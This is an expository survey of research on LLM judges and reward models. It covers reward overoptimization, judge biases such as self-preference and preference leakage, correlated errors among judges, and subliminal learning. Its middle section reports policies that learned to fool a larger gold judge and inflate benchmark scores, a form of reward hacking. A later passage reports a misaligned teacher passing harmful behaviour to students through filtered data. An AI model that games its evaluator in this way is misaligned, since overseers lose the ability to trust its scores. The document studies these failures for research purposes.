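The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

best of n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The number α measures how fast the gold score rises, and β measures how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both depend on the small model and the method. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best of n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

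Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10, this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so d = 1.18. Take α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are invented values, and suppose that the small model's score grows in proportion to d, as it roughly did in the experiments:

| Answers to choose from | d | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
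| 43 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

A developer who saw only the third column would keep increasing n, even though choosing from 60,000 answers is worse here than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

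One example question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the small model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the gold model could be wrong too.

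Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because the small model is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the small model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any increase in the small model's score is then noise, so the gold score rises half as fast but never drops.

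Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score fell less. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger reward models hardly beat chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping earlier, and it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

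Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

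### How far more labels can help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of labels. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that has learned from M comparisons, and may drift from its starting point by a divergence of at most K, can gain no more than

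σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better on average than the best relevant answer among those. With p = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to about 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow about 4.5. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), letting the policy drift further can't raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the judge's errors.

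The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached using each small judge. This score grew roughly with √(log M), though log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest judge. Under either fit, ten times as many comparisons improved the score only modestly. The scores also overstate what a developer with only the small judge could expect, because the researchers used the gold model to find the best stopping point.

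### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges that reason before giving a verdict do better on tests like JudgeBench, but those tests use fixed sets of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design to find out whether reasoning judges also work better in training.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI with downloadable weights, which scored answers from 0 to 9. About 164,000 of its scores served to train small judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output the score directly. The others first copied the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, then practiced by reinforcement learning with the reward

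1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A prediction of 7 when the gold score is 9 earns 1 − 4/81 ≈ 0.95, and an invalid score earns −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format.

The researchers then trained three policies against each judge: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Qwen3 with 4 billion. A run took up to 1,200 steps and about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge. At intervals, the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

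Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning followed Gao and colleagues' pattern. Most eventually got a perfect 9 from the training judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried. For policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, however, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

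The small judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set gave little warning of this difference. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | collapsed |
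| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter judge in the fourth row agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge in the second, but by this measure it was far better to train against. A fixed test covers only the kinds of answers that other models have already written, and a policy in training soon writes different ones.

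Judges that learned to reason without copying the gold judge failed. The successful 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score. A version that copied shorter reasoning, averaging 200 tokens, produced weaker policies, and one averaging 43 tokens produced the weakest. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge failed even with copied reasoning, though the scores of policies trained with it fell less than those of policies trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

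### What the gold judge was rewarding

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to get high scores by writing text that exploited weaknesses in the gold judge, rather than by giving better answers. The Llama policy did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

The judging instructions already told the gold judge to look for answers crafted to win a high score and to rate them very poorly. The researchers then rewrote the instructions several times, with rules aimed at this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

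The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The table includes a second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of the policy's answers instead of scoring each one. The scores include the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
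| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On these figures, a small model from 2024 nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in the spring of 2025. Without the style correction, the policy trained against the comparing judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model on the list. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which the researchers attributed to the different starting models.

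Liu and colleagues conclude that a strong training judge must copy the gold judge's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the small judge copied it closely enough to make the same errors. A policy that exploits an error only the small judge makes loses points with the gold judge, which produces the familiar collapse, but exploiting an error both judges make raises both scores. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it would explain why judges that had learned to reason on their own didn't have the same effect.

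This makes the gold score a less reliable check than it was in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a widening gap between the two scores showed that something was wrong. They had warned that their formulas might break down once policies could actively manipulate a judge, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fool a much larger judge after about 1,000 steps of trial and error, without being told the judge's weaknesses.

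Newer judges may be harder to fool, since a note addressed to the evaluator rarely swayed the GPT and Claude judges in Subramanian's tests. But the note was fixed, whereas a policy in training can try thousands of variations and keep whatever works. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and continually retraining them on the outputs that fool them.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

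Policies can also exploit a judge in more ordinary ways, by adding features that it overvalues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and so did four reward models trained on a popular open preference dataset.

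On average, the presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's (+0.36). Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on over 50%, which is worse than chance. Lists were the exception, because people liked them too.

Large models prompted to act as judges had similar faults. GPT-4 was already known to favor longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

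The preference dataset partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. In real answers, jargon may accompany expertise, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how even a slight tilt can grow. If jargon were the only difference between the answers, a 54.4% preference would correspond to a score gap of

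log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

When a reward model with this gap is used to choose between two otherwise equal answers, it picks the one with jargon 100% of the time, not 54.4%. A policy trained against it with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would make the answer with jargon e^(0.18/0.1), or about 6, times as likely as an equally good one without it. For lists, the gap is 0.64 and the factor is about 600. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the actual effects won't follow these figures exactly, but both effects can occur even if the reward model fits its training data accurately.

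### Training judges to ignore the cues

Bharadwaj and colleagues repair the reward model by adding examples in which the worse answer has the feature. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the reward model further on the preferred answers paired with the rewritten ones.

This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already chosen answers with lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often, so the extra training overcorrected.

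Zhou and colleagues got larger improvements with a similar method that covered all their kinds of cue. A Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters originally reversed 26.9% of its correct verdicts when they added a misleading cue. It reversed 20.7% after ordinary training as a judge, and 10.8% after training that included misleading cues. Copying the reasoning of a larger model, GPT-4o, helped, as it had in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A version that began by learning only the verdicts reversed 14.3%.

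Their results also suggest that the judges learned to do more than ignore the cues. After the repair, the Qwen judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the same pairs with cues added. A judge that ignored the cues would score about the same on both. The test usually put the cue in the worse answer, as the training data had done, so the judge could score higher by treating a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. Such a judge might mark down a good answer for citing a real source. To detect this, the test would need more pairs in which the better answer has the cue.

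## Judges that favour models related to them

A student can have an advantage with a judge it never trained against. Suppose a teacher usually opens with a one-line answer, continues under bold headings and closes with an offer of further help. A student that copies its answers learns the same style. If the teacher is later the evaluation judge and rates answers in that style higher, the student wins comparisons against another teacher's student whose answers are equally good but written differently.

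This arrangement is common, as with Zephyr and in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, because developers want the best available model for both jobs.

### Better answers or a biased judge?

In the simplest case, a model compares its own answers with another model's. If it picks its own 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better that often. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities by taking the majority verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a "gold judgement". It measures bias as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judgements give that judge.

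Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged their own answers against the other's on the same instructions. The win rate of Qwen's answers was 52.3% when Qwen judged, 50.0% when Llama judged, and 54.5% under the gold judgements. Relative to the gold judgements, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points. Without the gold judgements, Qwen would seem to favor itself slightly. The gold judgements are themselves imperfect, and matched the human choice on 74 of the 100 pairs that people also compared.

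By this measure, self-preference fell from 41.7 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased. But a very weak model can get a high self-preference score without favoring itself. Suppose its answers deserve to win 5% of the time and it can't tell good answers from bad, so it picks at random. It then picks its own answers 50% of the time, which is 45 points of bias by this measure.

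Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's, and recorded the probability the judge gave its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the reference, and recorded the probability again. They count as self-preference only the extra probability the judge gives its own answer over the replacement.

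On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so it judged poorly but showed almost no bias towards its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and the others' 42.7%, a real bias of 19.3 percentage points. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. The conclusion also held when the substitute answers contained the same mistake as the judge's.

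With the control, self-preference rose with model size instead of falling. Using Chen and colleagues' data, Roytburg and colleagues found almost none in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but 4.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 in the 32-billion one. The small models had mostly been guessing. The two methods also count different things. The gold-judgement score is the number of undeserved wins a judge gives itself minus the number of deserved wins it denies itself, and in a strong judge these can nearly cancel out.

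### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the same favoritism in a judge's verdicts on its students. The name is modelled on data leakage, in which test questions end up in the training data.

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers separately, which gave three versions of each student. They started from base models because chat versions might already have learned from another model's answers.
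3. They compared the versions of each student in pairs, on AlpacaEval and on the 500 harder questions of Arena-Hard. Both teachers of a pair judged it.

The two students in a pair differ only in who taught them. These are the verdicts on AlpacaEval for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

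Each judge ranks its own student first. The leakage score expresses this as a single number:

leakage score = ½ · [ (a₁ − m₁)/m₁ + (a₂ − m₂)/m₂ ]

Here a is the win rate a student gets from its own teacher, and m is the average of that rate and the one it gets from the other teacher. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and its own teacher gives it 55.1%, which is (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 = 19.9% higher. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and its own teacher gives it a rate 16.9% higher. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When win rates are near 50%, as here, the score is close to the number of percentage points by which a student's win rate falls when the other teacher judges it.

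The researchers averaged the scores over both tests and later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

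A score near zero shows that the two judges agree, but both could still be biased. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same style, each will reward the other's student as much as its own, and the score won't reveal the shared bias. A high score doesn't show which judge is biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against those people's votes, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

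### What makes the leak larger or smaller

Most of the follow-up experiments used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers (SFT) | 23.6% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
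| Answers by a more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between two answers (DPO) | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers shown in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

The results in the second and third rows are awkward for developers. A team that trains on an open model's answers may not know that the open model was itself trained on GPT-4o's answers, yet GPT-4o would still favor the team's model almost as much as one trained on those answers directly. In the tests with related judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training answers, but the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in one test and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the other.

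Judges favoured their own students much less after DPO than after SFT, perhaps because a choice between two answers shows less of the judge's style, or because DPO changed the students less. If GPT-4 has the same bias, it may have inflated the scores of the students trained to copy its answers in Sharma and colleagues' comparison.

When the researchers replaced part of the teacher's answers with human writing or other models' answers, the leakage score fell roughly in proportion, but no share of teacher answers was small enough to prevent leakage. Leakage tended to be greater with smaller students. In the Llama 3 family the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion, though among the Qwen2.5 models it peaked at 3 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns little from its teacher except features that recur in every answer, such as the format. Models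 trained to imitate ChatGPT had likewise learned its style before its knowledge.

The judges seem unable to tell whether an answer came from a model trained on their data. When asked, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. But a small text classifier could identify which of the three teachers had trained the model that wrote an answer 82% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. So the students' answers do contain traces of their teachers, and a judge can respond to those traces without being able to identify their source.

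Much of that mark is stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had nearly the same effect. Leakage was lowest on math questions, where style matters least.

The researchers tested remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared, each including one answer by a student of GPT-4 such as Vicuna. They measured GPT-4's bias as the share of the student's losses, as judged by people, that GPT-4 turned into wins, minus the share of its wins that GPT-4 turned into losses. The bias was 17.8 points without any remedy. It was 18.3 after warning the judge to be impartial, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. The only method that helped much was estimating the bias on similar held-out examples and subtracting it, which reduced it to 7.3.

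### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also resemble each other when neither has taught the other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap and tested whether judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

Counting how often two models agree doesn't measure how similar they are, because any two strong models will agree often. If two unrelated models each get 90% of questions right, they are both right on 0.9 · 0.9 = 81% of them by chance, compared with only 25% if each gets 50% right. The researchers' measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently. The formula divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

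Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Two different wrong answers therefore count as disagreement. For questions with n options, chance agreement is

p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option. The second term is the chance that both are wrong and land on the same wrong option.

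For example, suppose two models answer questions with four options and each assigns the correct option a probability of 80% on average. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If they agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. Two weaker models, at 50%, have a chance agreement of 0.25 + 0.25/3 ≈ 0.333. If they agree 60% of the time, CAPA is 0.40. The weaker pair agrees less often, but its agreement exceeds what its accuracy explains by a wider margin.

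The researchers then had nine judges mark free-text answers from a large set of models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. They used the multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

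Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, and was generally higher for small judges. Goel and colleagues can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

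A judge could plausibly favour a related model because the two share factual errors, even if the judge has no preference for the model's style. A judge that wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will pass every model that answers Sydney and fail those that answer Canberra. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style wouldn't fix this. A reference answer would help if it came from a source without the same error. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating a judge's agreement with a related model as independent verification.

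### Dissimilar teachers, converging models

Similarity also limits what a model can learn from another's labels. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a strong student model trains on a weak teacher's labels. The researchers repeated it with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Students improved more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher.

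To test whether the labels only bring out what the student already knows, the researchers looked at questions that the weak teacher got right and a copy of the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. The student answered 42% of these correctly, so it seems to have learned something from the teacher that it didn't already know. Students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. Training on correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%, and a student that combined what correct labels bring out with everything the teacher knew would have reached 89.2%.

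Such differences may be getting rarer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models with chat training. If the trend has continued since, a student is now more likely to make the same mistakes as its judge, even a judge from a different company.

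### Favoritism within families

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family when no model judges its own answers. Large and small models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders.

Li and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Both families therefore got 7.6 points more from their own judge. Gemma got 8.4 points more and Llama 3.4. Adding human verdicts on the same answers as a control for quality didn't reduce the effect. Comparing one judge's support for different families is a worse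 test, because it mixes bias with differences in answer quality. On that test the Qwen judge looks very biased, since it gave the other families only 46.0% on average, and the Yi judge looks fair, since it gave the other families 50.1%. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

Judges may favour related models partly because their text is more familiar. The judges gave each token of their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though familiar text might also be better by the judges' standards.

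Other evaluations have found little favoritism. *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a system that extracts recipes for making materials from scientific papers, compared the marks four models gave their own and one another's extractions, using human marks to correct for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 showed negligible self-preference, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly harsher on its own work. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly favored itself, and the correction reduced its apparent advantage from 1.28 to 0.44. The results may differ from those of other studies because checking an extraction against a paper depends less on taste than comparing two chatbot replies.

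### When a mixed panel fails

A common remedy is to combine the verdicts of several judges from different families, which reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges added an average of 6.7 points to their own family's support. If one judge in a panel of four does this, the panel's support for that family rises by about 1.7 points, while a model from a family with no judge on the panel gets no such increase. Awuni and colleagues also found that a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons, though ordinary disagreement between judges probably accounts for some of that.

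A mixed panel does less about mistakes that all its members make. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13 ≈ 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

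Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel of nine judges reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

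The test makes panels look somewhat worse than they are, because people disagree about many of its items. A developer also needs correct labels to know which judge is best. Kohli accepts earlier evidence that panels beat the average judge. But a unanimous verdict from judges from seven model families is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Developers can also train against a panel of judges. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search systems, argues that anything an evaluator can use, a developer can build into the system under test, including a whole ensemble of judges. It compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of an old keyword-matching method, which would then get a perfect score. The essay accepts that building a judge into a system often produces results that people prefer too, but it objects to using the same judge afterwards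 to rank the systems. It recommends checking judges against new human judgements of the current systems in every round. These need to be new because developers can train on human judgements as well.

### Screening judges for a dental-hygiene coach

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, faced most of these problems at once. They wanted a small model that could coach dental-hygiene students and run on a college's own computers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with feedback, and the researchers used up to 3,800 of them to train two student models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Five judges then scored the student models' feedback on the remaining 200 scenarios for seven qualities, including correctness and safety. Two judges came from the student models' families, and a third, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was related to the model that wrote the data.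 The other two, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were unrelated to the student models or the data.

To check whether judges favored their own family, the researchers compared the gap between the two students' scores from each related judge with the gap between their scores from Gemma. Five of the 14 comparisons favored the judge's own family, none of them significantly. But the test could have missed a moderate bias. For the Qwen judge's scores on following instructions, the 95% interval ran from 5 points against its own family to 8 points in favor.

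They also checked whether Claude favored students trained on Claude's writing. If it did, the marks it gave should have risen relative to GPT-6.1's as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to 3,800. No quality showed this pattern in both students. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because even the smallest training set came entirely from Claude, and a student may need only 1,000 examples to pick up a style. All five judges also used Claude's feedback as the reference when marking correctness and completeness, so any reward for resembling Claude would raise GPT-6.1's marks too, and the comparison couldn't detect it.

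The screening did reveal other faults. Qwen3-8B sometimes kept producing repeated or invented text until it hit the length limit. GPT-6.1 reported invented claims in 39% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and Claude in 19%. Across both students, GPT-6.1 flagged 39 answers that no other judge flagged. A majority vote would dismiss all 39, which would be a mistake if the other four judges tend to miss the same faults.

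The researchers plan to have dental-hygiene experts grade answers without seeing the judges' marks, and to keep a judge only if it agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Until that grading is done, nobody knows whether those 39 flags are false alarms or mark errors that four judges missed.

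## Hidden traits passed from teacher to student

A judge that favors its own students mostly responds to features a reader can also see, such as headings and stock phrases. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait. In their experiments, the teacher wrote all of the student's training text. Later researchers found a weaker and less consistent form of the effect when the teacher only chose between the student's own answers, and even when it only scored them.

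### Number sequences from a teacher that loves owls

The main experiment went as follows.

1. The researchers told a model in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, producing text such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discarded every reply that didn't fit a strict numbers-only format.
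4. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining replies by SFT, without the owl prompt. The researchers then asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) is a press release on the version published in *Nature*. It reports that students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favorite. Both groups trained on number sequences, so that kind of training can't explain the difference.

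Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become misaligned after learning to write insecure code. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems and the researchers kept only the correct, harmless ones. Students of well-behaved teachers didn't change in this way.

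The press release acknowledges that a favorite animal is a very simple trait, but skills can spread in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then wrote answers to general instructions. A student built on the same model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting after training on those answers. A control student, whose teacher hadn't been trained to count letters, stayed at the base model's level of about 27%. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026), teachers counted the shapes in a picture and wrote numbers from a range set by the count. Their students picked the teacher's favorite animal from six photographs up to about 10 points more often than control students.

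Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter might have missed some references to owls. They read many of the examples and asked language models to detect the trait, but neither method worked reliably. Better evidence against missed references came from using a different student model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to one built on Qwen2.5, which should have been able to learn it too if the numbers had carried some general hint of owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved model.

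### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) reduce the core of the proof to two equations.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's parameters after it acquires the trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output the student will copy changes when each parameter changes. If Δ is small,

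change in the teacher's outputs ≈ JΔ

The student is still at θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent on the squared gap, with learning rate η, changes the student's parameters by

δ = η · JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step points partly towards the teacher unless JΔ is zero. JΔ is zero only when acquiring the trait didn't affect the copied outputs.

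In an invented example, the teacher and student start with the same two parameters, a = 0 and b = 0, and the student is trained to copy one output, a + 2b. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters to (3, 1), so its output rises to 5. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student's first step is 0.1 · 5 · (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), which reduces the distance between its parameters and the teacher's from 3.16 to 2.5.

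Getting closer to the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. If the love of owls were measured by a − b, the teacher would be at 2 and the student at −0.5. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) rule out this mismatch in the simplest case by assuming that the teacher also took one small step, in the direction that increases the trait fastest. In the example, the trait would then be proportional to 3a + b, and the student's step would raise 3a + b by 2.5.

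The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different parameters. The gap between their outputs then includes every difference between the two models, not just the new trait, and a training step can move the student towards the teacher or away from it. So the theorem explains why the trait didn't reach Qwen2.5, but it doesn't prove that such transfer is impossible.

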